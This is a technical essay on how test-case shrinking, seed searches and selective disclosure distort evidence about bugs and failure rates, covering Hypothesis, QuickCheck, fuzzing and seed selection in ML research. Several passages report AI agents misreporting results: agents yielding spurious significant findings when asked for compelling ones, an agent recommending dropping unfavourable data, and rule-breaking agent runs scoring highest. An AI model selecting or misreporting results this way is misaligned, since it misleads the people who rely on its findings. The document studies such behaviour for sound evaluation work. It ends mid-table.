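The last tree is as simple as a tree can be and still crash the program. Hypothesis found it without any instructions about trees, because each step only edited a string of ones and zeros.

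Shrinking the sequence of choices can produce only inputs that the generator could have produced. If the generator for `pick` always adds one item before choosing whether to add another, no sequence of choices gives an empty list. But if a generator allows forbidden inputs, shrinking can still produce them.

For example, the C language leaves the effect of some operations undefined. A compiler may do anything with a program that uses them, so such a program can't show that the compiler is wrong. Csmith avoids undefined behaviour, but *Programmable Property-Based Testing* (Keles, Frank and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shrinker that knows only C's grammar is likely to introduce it. Such a shrinker needs a separate tool to reject invalid programs.

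Staying within the generator can leave larger programs after shrinking. MacIver and Donaldson used three tools to shrink 200 Csmith programs that exposed bugs in old compilers. Hypothesis reduced the average size from 1,964 bytes to 812, a delta-debugging tool to 345, and C-Reduce, a specialised shrinker for C, to 120. Part of the gap was unavoidable because the smallest program Csmith can generate is 410 bytes. On 200 Python programs, the three tools did about equally well, with averages between 71 and 76 bytes.

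In a code-review debate, a larger program that is certainly valid is often better evidence than a smaller one that may have undefined behaviour. A judge can get help reading 812 bytes of code, but may need an expert to settle a dispute over undefined behaviour.

### Drawing the seed as an input

Hypothesis can shrink a program's seed along with its input. The test below treats both as values to draw.

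```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=1),
       st.integers(min_value=0))
def test_pick(items, seed):
    assert pick(items, seed) in items
```

Suppose the first failure is a ten-item list with seed 2. That seed gives 0.9560, which multiplied by ten is 9.56. This rounds to 10, so the run crashes. It still crashes as items are removed one by one, down to a single item. The seed can then drop from 2 to 0, because seed 0 gives 0.8444, which rounds to 1. The integer in the list also shrinks to zero, so the final counterexample is the list [0] with seed 0.

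Seed 0 is easier to type than seed 8,341,077, but it isn't otherwise simpler, because neighbouring seeds give unrelated random numbers. A judge who sees seed 0 may also wrongly think that the critic just used the obvious seed, when the shrinker tried many combinations before reaching it.

Programs that use Python's shared random generator, instead of accepting a seed as `pick` does, need more care. Hypothesis's source code shows that it seeds the shared Python and NumPy generators with 0 before running a test and restores their previous state afterwards. This makes failures repeatable, but the program gets the same random numbers every time.

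Suppose `pick` used the shared generator, and a Hypothesis test called it once on each list. The random number would always be 0.8444, so `pick` would crash on lists of one, two or three items and pass on all longer lists, although the real failure rate on four items is 12.5%. If the specification allowed only lists of four or more items, the test would always pass. A defender could report thousands of successful runs on different lists, all with the same seed.

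Hypothesis' *Strategies Reference* gives two remedies. A test can use `random_module()`, which draws a seed for the shared generators as part of the input, prints it when the test fails and shrinks it towards zero. Or, if the program accepts a generator object, the test can supply one from `randoms()`. By default, Hypothesis chooses the numbers this object returns, which tends to expose bugs that would otherwise be very rare.

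Numbers chosen by Hypothesis don't follow their usual distribution, so they can't be used to measure a failure rate. The `use_true_random` option restores that distribution. A failure found with chosen numbers also doesn't prove that some seed makes the program fail, because it may depend on a sequence that a real generator can't produce from any seed. A critic who claims that such a seed exists still has to find it.

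### How close shrinkers get to the simplest failure

In August 2026, Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos compared three Haskell libraries on how close each comes to the simplest failing input and how long it takes. QuickCheck shrinks the input directly, while Hedgehog and Falsify, like Hypothesis, build shrinking into the generator.

They used ETNA, a benchmark of programs with planted bugs. It contains 167 tasks, each pairing a bug with a property that the bug violates. The programs handle two kinds of search tree and two small formal programming languages. For the trees, the researchers tried three kinds of generator:

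- one that makes arbitrary trees and discards the invalid ones;
- one that builds only valid trees;
- one that makes a tree by inserting items one at a time.

For the two languages, they used only the first two methods. For QuickCheck, they used shrinkers that a library derives automatically instead of writing special ones.

Another tool looked for the simplest failing input for each task by testing inputs in a systematic order until one failed. It found one for every task except 24 of the 58 on one kind of tree. The researchers then counted how many edits separated each library's answer from that input.

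With generators that built only valid inputs, QuickCheck came closest to the simplest failure for both kinds of tree and for the more complex language. It was closer by at most a few edits on the trees, but on the more complex language it was typically 60 edits closer than Hedgehog and 52 closer than Falsify. On the simpler language, Falsify found smaller counterexamples than the other two, but its lead over QuickCheck in edits was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With generators that discarded invalid inputs, shrinking made little difference for any library because the first failures were already small.

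QuickCheck was also usually the fastest at shrinking, but the typical differences were under 50 milliseconds, too small to matter in a debate. On slow programs, the number of candidates a library has to test would matter more. With the valid-only generators, 26–56% of Hedgehog's candidates still failed, compared with 5–12% for QuickCheck and 2–3% for Falsify. Hedgehog therefore wasted fewer tests, but its final results weren't consistently better.

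The comparison probably favours QuickCheck somewhat, because the generators were originally QuickCheck code and counting edits suits a library that edits the input directly. The researchers also didn't measure how long people took to debug, so nobody knows whether being 52 edits closer would help a judge. Hypothesis itself was not in the comparison. Still, a critic can't use these results to claim that a particular library always finds the simplest failure.

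### Whether shrinking is cherry-picking

A shrinker may test hundreds of inputs and report only one. This selection doesn't weaken a claim that a bug exists, as long as the reported input is permitted and violates the same property as the original. The judge then no longer needs the original failing run.

Shrinking often moves from one bug to another, a problem called slippage. The example in Hypothesis' *When multiple bugs attack* is a test that the mean of a list lies between its smallest and largest items. The test can fail in several ways, including through rounding, which makes the mean of three copies of 3002399751580415.0 come out slightly below that number. A shrinker that accepts any failure will end up at the empty list, where the test itself crashes because there is no smallest item. The rounding error then disappears from the report.

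In a debate, slippage can make the critic lose an argument it would otherwise have won. If the specification excludes empty lists, the defender can dismiss the shrunk case, and the judge may never hear about the rounding error. If the specification allows them, the critic has still proved that a bug exists, but not the one it described.

Hypothesis reduces slippage by shrinking different failures separately. It treats two failures as different if they raise different types of error or come from different lines of code. A judge can apply the same test to the original failure and the shrunk one. The test is deliberately cautious, and it can't distinguish the rounding error from an infinite value in the list, because both fail on the same line.

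A critic can also make the opposite mistake and count one bug several times. MacIver (2020) discusses a test that fails whenever a scrambled combination of three numbers ends in 09. On different runs, Hypothesis shrank the failures to three different local minima, (5, 6, 5), (0, 4, 0) and (−114, −114, −26354), all from the same bug.

A shrunk case is also a poor guide to how serious a bug is. In Hypothesis' *The Threshold Problem*, a programmer tested whether a numerical error stayed below a limit of, say, 0.5. The error could be arbitrarily large, but Hypothesis reported one of 0.500001, which looked like harmless rounding. The shrinker had looked for the simplest input that broke the limit, and simple inputs tended to exceed it only slightly.

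The same effect can stop a failure from replaying. Hypothesis fails a test that runs longer than a deadline, and shrinking such a failure produces an input that is barely too slow. If the deadline is 200 milliseconds, the input might take 201 on one run and 199 on the next. Hypothesis now shrinks against a higher limit, halfway between the deadline and the longest time it has seen, so the final input should exceed the real deadline by a clear margin.

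Shrinking makes the bug in `pick` look worse, because it replaces a ten-item list with a one-item list that crashes ten times as often. Neither list shows how often `pick` fails in normal use.

Round numbers can be similarly misleading. The scale in the Wald failure was exactly 2^−8, probably because Hypothesis tends to produce round values, but the same cancellation happens at scales that aren't round.

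Hypothesis gives the judge some help in seeing which details matter. After shrinking, it tries to vary parts of the input separately. In a test that divides x by y, for example, it reports x = 0 and y = 0 as the failing case, with a note that x could be any other generated value. The judge can then see that the failure depends on y being zero, whatever the value of x. This helps in judging how widely the bug applies among the inputs the generator can make, but not how often users will divide by zero.

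A critic should show the judge the shrunk case first because it is easier to check. The critic should also keep the original failing run available so the judge can check whether shrinking has changed the bug or its apparent size.

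## Rate claims: how searching over seeds distorts the evidence

A critic who has proved that a bug exists will often then argue that it is common. Suppose both sides agree that a program sometimes fails on a certain input, but the critic puts the failure rate at 5% and the defender puts it at 0.1%. The critic shows the judge a failing seed, and the judge replays it and sees the failure. How far this should shift the judge toward the critic's figure depends on how many seeds the critic tried.

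### What one displayed failure is worth

The usual way to compare two hypotheses is the likelihood ratio, which here is the probability of the evidence if the critic is right divided by its probability if the defender is right. If the critic tried one random seed and it failed, the ratio is 0.05/0.001 = 50. A judge who started at 50-50 should then be 98% confident in the critic's figure.

If the critic tried N seeds and would have shown any failure it found, the judge has learned only that at least one of N runs failed. The ratio is then

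(1 − 0.95^N) / (1 − 0.999^N)

| Seeds tried (N) | Chance of a failure to show if p = 5% | Chance if p = 0.1% | Likelihood ratio | Judge's confidence in 5%, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 98% |
| 10 | 40% | 1.0% | 40 | 98% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 9.5% | 10 | 91% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% | 1.00 | 50% |

For small N, the chance of finding at least one failure grows roughly in proportion to N under both figures, so the ratio stays near 50. As N increases, the chance under the critic's figure levels off near 100% while the chance under the defender's figure catches up. After 10,000 seeds, the critic will have found a failure regardless of who is right. Similarly, Kaur (2026) argues about attacks on AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an attack's value as evidence depends on how differently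 it performs against safe and unsafe models, which a high success rate alone doesn't show.

The judge usually doesn't know N, and even a small chance that N is large greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that the critic tried a single seed but allows a 1% chance that it tried 10,000. The ratio falls from 50 to about 5.4. If the judge considers one seed and 10,000 equally likely, the ratio is 1.05.

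Disclosing the other results can make the evidence favour the other side. If the critic ran 100 seeds and exactly one failed, the ratio is 50 × (0.95/0.999)^99, or about 0.34, which favours the defender by nearly three to one. A 5% failure rate should have produced about five failures. Kaur gives a similar case in which a model produces one harmful output in 520 prompts. That result favours a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by nearly seven to one.

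### Passing seeds

A defender can search for passing seeds in the same way. A hundred passes on random seeds would be strong evidence for the defender's 0.1% failure rate over a 5% rate, with a likelihood ratio of about 150, because a program that fails 5% of the time passes 100 runs in a row only 0.6% of the time. But if the defender ran 120 seeds and left out the failures, the 100 passes are almost no evidence, because a program that fails 5% of the time would nearly always pass at least 100 of 120 runs.

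Showing consecutive seeds doesn't prevent cherry-picking if the defender chooses where to start. In 10,000 runs of a program that fails 5% of the time, there is about a 95% chance that some stretch of 100 consecutive seeds contains no failure. The defender could then truthfully report, for example, that seeds 4,211 to 4,310 all passed.

### Tests that correct code sometimes fails

Some properties of code that uses randomness hold only on average. Python's random() should return numbers that average 0.5, so a programmer might call it 100 times and check that the mean lies between 0.405 and 0.595. Those limits are about 3.3 standard deviations from 0.5, and a perfect generator will produce a mean outside them on about 0.1% of seeds.

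A critic who tries 5,000 seeds on this test has a 1 − 0.999^5000 chance, or about 99.3%, of finding a failure even though the code is correct. The failure will recur every time the judge replays it, just like the crash in `pick`. But it is evidence about a rate rather than a counterexample, because correct code isn't guaranteed to pass this test on every seed. A correct generator should produce about five failures in 5,000 seeds, while 100 failures would show that something is wrong.

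A judge who suspects that someone searched over seeds can run the test on new ones. Correct code would fail on two new seeds only about once in a million attempts. Two passes would be much weaker evidence, since a slightly faulty generator might fail on only a few percent of seeds.

MacIver separates two kinds of error in *The pain of randomized testing* (2015). In a false positive, a test fails although the code is correct. In a false negative, the test passes because it missed a real bug by chance. Ordinary Hypothesis tests produce many false negatives and generally no false positives. Hypothesis's tests of itself show the opposite pattern because they check that the library can find known counterexamples, so an unlucky search makes a test fail on correct code. About a quarter of the library's failed builds at the time were spurious failures from randomised testing.

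A fixed seed makes results repeatable, but a test that misses a bug on that seed will keep missing it. MacIver preferred to run a long search separately, save every failing input, and have the routine tests replay only those inputs. This works well for existence claims, but it couldn't help with Hypothesis's own tests, because much of what they check is inherently random. If a correct generator missed its expected average on one seed and that seed was saved, the test would fail on every replay.

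Benchmarks for AI-written code also contain unreliable tests. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues for AI systems to fix, had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. Some suites occasionally rejected the benchmark's own reference solution. Others accepted faulty solutions on lucky runs, for example when a program left the items of a Python set in arbitrary order. A critic could therefore rerun such a suite until it rejected a correct patch, or a defender could rerun one until it accepted a faulty patch.

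The simplest remedy is to make false alarms extremely rare. Hughes, one of QuickCheck's creators, proposes in his slides *Testing statistical properties* that a test should never fail by chance in the lifetime of a project, and uses a threshold of one in a billion. The test of random() can meet this threshold with the same limits and only about 350 draws instead of 100. A critic who then searched 5,000 seeds would have about a five-in-a-million chance of finding a false alarm.

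Hughes also shows why nobody should shrink this kind of evidence. One test checked whether a generator returned True at least 80% of the time, but the generator returned True only half the time. QuickCheck found a failing list of results and shrank it to 13 Falses in a row. If the 80% figure were right, 13 Falses in a row would have a probability of 0.2^13, just under one in a billion. But the shrinker made that sequence by simplifying a longer list, not by sampling at random, and it would have arrived at something similar from almost any list that failed.

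### Choosing the block, the input or the moment to stop

A critic can mislead the judge even if it shows every result in its sample. Suppose a program fails 1% of the time, and the critic runs it on 5,000 seeds, divides the results into 50 blocks of 100, and presents the worst block in full. A given block has only a 1.8% chance of containing four or more failures, but the chance that at least one of the 50 does is about 60%. If the critic can start the block at any seed, the chance rises to about 90%. When such a block exists, the judge sees 100 consecutive seeds with a failure rate at least four times the true one.

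The same arithmetic applies when a critic searches for an input to support a mixed claim. It might try 50 inputs with 100 seeds each and report the one with the most failures. If every input fails on 1% of seeds, the reported input will again have four or more failures about 60% of the time. The critic is entitled to choose the input, but it needs to measure that input's failure rate on new seeds, not on the runs that made it stand out.

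*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports a real case of block selection in experiments comparing two versions of a product. The experimenters wanted positive results, and in some sessions an AI agent recommended techniques such as removing the readings from unfavourable days.

Stopping at a convenient moment is harder to notice, because the critic can disclose every run. Suppose the critic runs random seeds until one fails, then reports one failure in k runs and estimates the failure rate as 1/k. If the true rate is p, the average of these estimates is p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p), which is 4.7% when p = 1%. The average is too high because the critic always stops just after a failure, and an early failure gives a very high estimate.

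There is good evidence that AI agents select results when asked for a strong one. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. A sound test would report a statistically significant effect 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time. The highest rate among four agents was 98%. Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses they had considered, but this didn't guarantee a 5% rate, because they had also chosen which analyses to count after looking at the data.

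An agent doesn't always behave this way. Reviewers of the logs and code in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative findings. But that study covered only two projects, and a critic rewarded for winning is closer to an agent instructed to find something compelling.

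Gunsilius and colleagues also propose a correction that works because an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of the first attempt. They rerun the agent on random subsets of the data and record how often it chooses the original analysis. λ is the rate at which it chooses that analysis when the result looks at least as favourable as the original, divided by the rate at which it chooses it overall. The corrected p-value is λ times the reported one. If an agent reports a p-value of 3% and λ is 2, the corrected p-value is 6%, which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

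A judge could apply this method to a critic's statistical claims, but would need access to the critic and enough compute for many reruns. The method also requires the agent's selection habits to be stable. For a dispute about failure rates, running the program again on new seeds usually takes much less compute.

### Reporting every run

If the critic fixes N beforehand, draws N seeds at random, and reports every result, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution with the true failure rate p, so the average of failures/N is p. This holds even if the critic hoped for failures, because the critic had no decisions left to make after seeing the results. Selection bias comes from choosing which results to show the judge, and full disclosure removes that choice.

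Knowing N, the number of seeds run, would help a judge even without all the results. In *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, Gao (2022) studies a sender who can drop observations but can't invent them. If the receiver knows how much data the sender has, attempts to mislead fail. If a judge knows that the critic ran 100 seeds but sees only five failures, the judge can assume that the other 95 runs passed, since the critic would have shown any further failures.

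When the receiver doesn't know the size of the dataset, a sender with a lot of data can trim it to look like a smaller, more favourable set. Honest senders with little data suffer because the receiver can't distinguish them from senders who trimmed theirs. A critic who really did find a failure on its first seed would have the same difficulty in a debate.

AI developers often omit the number of attempts (N) from their own reports or use inconsistent values. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a report on Google's Gemini that counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in N attempts, with N ranging from 5 to 30. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would pass such a challenge 23% of the time with 5 attempts and 79% with 30.

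A critic should therefore keep a log of every run, including abandoned batches. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) required AI systems that carry out research projects to keep such a log, so that the researchers could check whether the systems had tried many models on the test data and reported only the best. The judge can easily spot-check a critic's log by replaying any run from its seed. But replaying can't reveal runs that the critic left out, which is one reason to fix the seeds in advance.

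### How much a count can show

Suppose the critic reports 3 failures in 100 random runs. The observed rate is 3%, but the true rate could easily be higher or lower. An exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of rates that are reasonably compatible with the count:

- At the lower end, a program would have only a 2.5% chance of producing three or more failures.
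- At the upper end, it would have only a 2.5% chance of producing three or fewer.

For 3 failures in 100, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. It rules out the defender's 0.1% but not the critic's 5%. SciPy can calculate it in one line:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest
binomtest(3, 100).proportion_ci(0.95, method="exact")
```

A more familiar formula, based on the normal distribution, gives −0.3% to 6.3%, which includes impossible negative failure rates. With zero failures, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the judge can be certain the program never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the formula usually understates uncertainty in small samples. In their simulations with 100 results each, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

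Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval wider than necessary and prefer the Wilson interval, which here gives 1.0% to 8.5%, or a simple Bayesian one. In an adversarial debate, accepting the extra width is reasonable because the exact interval's coverage guarantee holds at every failure rate, and the difference rarely decides a dispute.

None of these intervals can correct for selection. If a program fails 1% of the time and a critic picks the worst of 50 blocks of 100 runs, that block might have four failures. Its exact interval would be 1.1% to 9.9%, which excludes the true rate.

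If n runs produce no failures, the judge can use the rule of three, which gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. The chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate, and setting that equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the concern behind the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned doctors that seeing no complications doesn't mean there is no risk.

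| To rule out a failure rate of | Passing runs needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Twenty passes can't rule out a failure rate of 10%. A defender who claims that failures are rarer than one in a thousand needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, which may be easy for `pick` but impractical for a program that trains a neural network.

### Stopping early without bias

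Fixing N in advance can waste runs. If the first five all fail, nobody needs to see another 95. However, the intervals above assume that the results didn't influence when testing stopped, and a critic who recalculates after every run can stop when the interval happens to favour their claim.

Anytime-valid methods keep their guarantee however often the debaters look at the results and whenever they stop. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains these methods as a bet against a hypothesis, in a game that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. A large profit is evidence that the hypothesis is false. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the rule behind this guarantee, Ville's inequality. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that a stake of 1 ever grows to c or more is at most 1/c.

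The likelihood ratio from the start of this section can serve as the bet. Suppose the judge starts with a value of 1 and draws fresh seeds one at a time. Each failure multiplies the value by 50, which is 0.05/0.001, and each pass multiplies it by 0.95/0.999, or about 0.951. The judge rules for the critic if the value ever reaches 20. If the defender is right that the failure rate is 0.1% or lower, the chance that the judge rules for the critic is at most 1/20, or 5%, however long the test continues.

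One failure in the first 19 runs, or two in the first 98, is enough to bring the value to 20. If the true rate is 5%, the test ends within 19 runs about 62% of the time. The judge can also rule for the defender if the value falls to 1/20, which takes 60 passes in a row. If the true rate is between the two claims, such as 1%, the test may end either way, and neither guarantee applies.

The judge must count every run, in an order that nobody chose after seeing the results. If a critic could put a failing seed first, the value would jump straight to 50. Statisticians have long used this kind of test. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) names Wald's sequential likelihood ratio test as the most straightforward example. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes that Bayesian comparisons are equally safe under early stopping only if the hypotheses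 and prior beliefs meet certain conditions.

QuickCheck uses a cruder method to test how often a certain kind of test case occurs. It checks the count only after 100 tests, 200, 400 and so on, and by default it draws a conclusion only when the chance of error is at most about one in a billion. Twenty checks would cover more than 50 million tests, and the chances of error at each check would still add up to only about 20 in a billion.

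Hughes gives another reason for debaters to choose rates with a gap between them. A test of whether a rate is above or below exactly 50% may never finish if the true rate is 50%. By default, QuickCheck accepts a rate once there is enough evidence that the true rate is at least 90% of the required one.

After the critic has found several bugs and the programmer has fixed them, the defender may claim that new kinds of failure are now rare. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method for checking this claim, which calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next run will produce a new kind of failure. A developer can check the limit after every run and stop testing when it is low enough. On records of real coding-agent sessions, the limit was tighter than a standard one that is valid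 only for a sample size chosen in advance.

### Guided search

Full disclosure makes a random sample trustworthy, but a guided search isn't a random sample even when it is fully disclosed. Fuzzing, which tests programs with large numbers of automatically generated inputs, shows the difference. A simple fuzzer generates each input independently. A greybox fuzzer tracks which parts of the program each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new code, and makes small changes to them to produce the next ones. It finds more bugs because earlier results influence what it tries.

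Suppose a program calls `pick` only on lists of a thousand items, and `pick` crashes on 0.05% of those calls. A search that learned to prefer short lists would soon be trying mostly one-item lists, which crash half the time. Even if the critic published the complete log, about 50% of the runs in it would be failures. That figure would measure how well the search had learned to find crashes.

The critic could reweight the results if it had exact figures for how much more often the search tried each input than users do. Li and colleagues extend their method to tests that draw tasks from a different distribution than real use does, provided the difference is known. But a greybox fuzzer's probability of trying each input changes with each discovery, and working it out is rarely practical.

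Estimating the chance of finding another bug is difficult even when only the fuzzer's own inputs matter. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, explain that a fuzzer becomes more likely to discover a particular bug as it collects better inputs to modify. Methods designed for independent inputs don't account for this and substantially underestimate the risk, so a tester who trusts them may stop a search that needs to run orders of magnitude longer.

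Newer estimates are still inaccurate. Lee and Böhme (*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, 2025) tested three estimation methods on eight programs, running a greybox fuzzer for 24 hours at a time. Each method estimated the chance that the next input would reach new code, which serves as an upper limit on the chance of finding a new bug. On average, one method's estimates were too low by a factor of more than 2,000, while those of the other two, including their own improved version, were too high by factors of roughly 70 and 30. A program's defender or critic could therefore make it look safe or dangerous by choosing which method to cite.

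A search over seeds alone is different, because a failure on one seed doesn't help the critic choose the next one. If the critic runs an ordinary seeded program on one fixed input and discloses every seed, the results estimate that input's failure rate, p. A critic making a mixed claim can therefore use a fuzzer to find the most fragile input and then measure its failure rate on fresh seeds.

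## Seed selection in machine-learning research and competitions

A reviewer deciding whether a change to training code helps usually has no crash to replay. Instead, the reviewer compares the test scores of models trained with each version of the code, and those scores depend partly on chance. A training seed typically fixes a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. An evaluation seed fixes the random choices a language model makes as it generates answers. "This patch improves the model" is therefore a claim about average scores across seeds, and either side of a debate could search for seeds that favor its position.

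Running both versions on the same seed doesn't remove luck from the comparison. If the patch changes how many random numbers the program draws, the two versions' random choices will be unrelated from that point on.

### How far a score moves

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine open models on three mathematics tests, 20 times each, changing only the evaluation seed. Scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points, with the largest differences on the two smallest tests. One of these, the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, has only 30 questions, so one lucky answer adds 3.3 points.

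They then re-tested published methods under identical conditions, averaging ten seeds on the small tests and three on the others. Nine of the models were versions of a small DeepSeek model that other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning. Only one, DeepScaleR, was robustly better than the original across the tests. Two of the other eight had been trained to give shorter answers, so nobody expected them to improve. The developers of three more, the Open-RS models, had reported gains of 10–15%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Gains from other kinds of training, including training on worked solutions from larger models, held up better.

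Seed selection could easily produce gains of this size. The original DeepSeek model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds. If its scores roughly follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs would score about 36% on average. DeepScaleR averaged 37.0%, so reporting only the best of ten runs would make the original model look almost as good.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds on small tests, but ten would still leave a standard error of about 1.5 points in that model's average. If both versions' scores varied as much between seeds, a reviewer would need about 40 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of three points. Fixing the seed also doesn't guarantee the same score on another computer cluster. One model's AIME results differed by up to 8 points between clusters, even after averaging over seeds.

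Averages of a few runs can also mislead. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that averages from two sets of five runs may differ on the 2025 AIME exam. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports results for newer models under three evaluation seeds, with eight answers per question for each seed. Qwen3-1.7B scored between 20.4% and 27.1% on the HMMT 2025 contest. The seed that gave its best score there gave its worst on the 2024 and 2026 AIME exams. Averaged over four contests, its scores differed by only 1.3 points between seeds, so a debater who had to report all four would have much less room to choose a favorable seed.

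*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the training seed. Scores varied more between those runs than with any tested change to the data or training recipe. However, all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, and the length of their reasoning hardly varied.

Scores on some tests barely change with the seed. *DERELAB* (2026) describes a benchmark that generates reasoning questions at random. Eight models answered 20 sets of easy questions, and no model's scores differed significantly between sets. A reviewer therefore needs to measure the spread in scores across seeds on the test in dispute, because a figure from another test may be far too high or too low.

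*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that, on its coding-agent task, detecting one model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version, and telling the agents apart takes 39 to 113. The highest scores came disproportionately from runs in which the agent broke the rules, so anyone who reported only the best run would be more likely to report one of these.

### The golden seed

Researchers who catalogue questionable practices in machine learning use the term "golden seed" for training or tuning a model with many seeds and keeping the best. They count it as cherry-picking, along with choosing an easier benchmark or a more favorable prompt after seeing the results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists tuning the seed among the ways experimenters can obtain the responses they want.

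Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much this practice inflates scores on 1,965 datasets. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. For random forests, which combine many randomly built decision trees, the best seed beat the average by these amounts:

| Seeds tried | Average inflation in AUC |
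|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.026 |

Each doubling of the number of seeds adds only about 0.003 to the inflation. But trying five seeds produces nearly half the inflation of trying a hundred, so limiting computing time is weak protection against seed selection. The inflation was zero for logistic regression, which learned the same model on every seed.

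Other experiments by Roth found larger effects, with an average inflation of 0.045 from choosing the best of ten seeds. Inflation was smaller with more data, falling from 0.137 with 50 rows to 0.059 with 2,000 and 0.005 with 10,000. The last figure comes from a different group of datasets, so sample size may not explain all of the drop.

A slightly inflated result can change which of two methods a reviewer judges better. In Roth's comparison of algorithms, changing the seed reversed which one looked better about 10% of the time.

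### The rules of Parameter Golf

In OpenAI's 2026 contest Parameter Golf, participants competed to train the best language model in ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs. The code and compressed model together had to fit in 16 MB. The score was the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower was better. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants, most of whom mentioned using AI coding agents.

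*Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that the record fell from 1.2244 to 1.058, but that single techniques rarely improved a score by more than 1%. When improvements are that small, a lucky seed can be mistaken for a better technique.

*OpenAI's Parameter Golf*, a guide from Runpod, the cloud company that partnered with OpenAI on the contest, says a new record had to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, a unit of prediction error. Entrants also had to provide enough run logs to show significance at p < 0.01, which typically took three runs. The contest documentation on Mintlify, a site that hosts software manuals, says entrants could tune settings over a series of runs but couldn't run thousands of seeds and submit the best result without disclosing it.

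The 0.005 margin stops people from taking the record with a copy of the same code. Without it, an entrant could rerun the record-holding program until it scored slightly better, since about half of runs would beat its average. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.002 nats, a rerun would beat the program's average by 0.005 only about once in 160 tries.

The significance rule stops an entrant from relying on that one run. With three runs and an ordinary one-sided t-test, p falls below 0.01 only if the runs' average beats the required score by about four times their standard deviation. So three runs are enough only when they agree closely or beat the required score by a wide margin.

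The test assumes that nobody chose the three runs for their scores. Suppose a patch improves on the record by 0.004 nats, less than the required 0.005, and scores have the same spread as before. Three unselected runs would pass less than 1% of the time. But an entrant who ran 50 seeds would get about 15 runs that beat the record by more than 0.005, and could almost always find three among them that pass. For example, improvements of 0.0061, 0.0062 and 0.0064 give a p-value of about 0.0025. The entrant can choose good runs whose scores are also close together, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

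The contest therefore also needed a rule against undisclosed seed searches, although such a rule is hard to enforce. OpenAI's terms required a training log and a script for running the code, and the company independently reproduced every record on the leaderboard. This catches invented scores and broken code, but rerunning the entrant's chosen seeds would also reproduce the entrant's luck. Testing whether the code is better on average requires new seeds.

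In this kind of contest, a golden seed can still prove that the entrant has a model that fits in 16 MB and reaches the stated score on the test text. That is an existence claim about one model, and anyone can check it. The claim that the new code trains better models is a rate claim, which usually matters more to a reviewer deciding whether to accept a patch.

Later entrants can build on a misleading score before anyone catches it. OpenAI found that when submissions outside the rules scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied them and kept developing the same invalid approach. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar measured techniques again among competitive submissions, most showed smaller gains than before. The earlier gains were not necessarily luck, because strong entries may already have had other ways of getting the same benefit. The smaller gains are still a good reason to test a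 patch on the current code.

The choice of acceptance rule can change a result. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents compete to train a small language model to a target accuracy in as few steps as possible. The starting program had qualified for the public leaderboard at 3,250 steps but needed 3,290 to pass the company's own check.

### AI systems that choose their own results

Audits have tested for this kind of selection in AI scientist systems, which design experiments, run them and write papers. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. In both systems, a language model scores or compares candidate experiments to decide which to pursue.

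The researchers took five candidates from each of 20 projects. Within each project, the candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. The researchers then reversed only the test scores, so the candidate that did best in training appeared to do worst on the test. A system that followed good practice and chose a model without looking at its test score would have made the same choices as before.

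| System | Candidate | Chosen with original test scores | Chosen with reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
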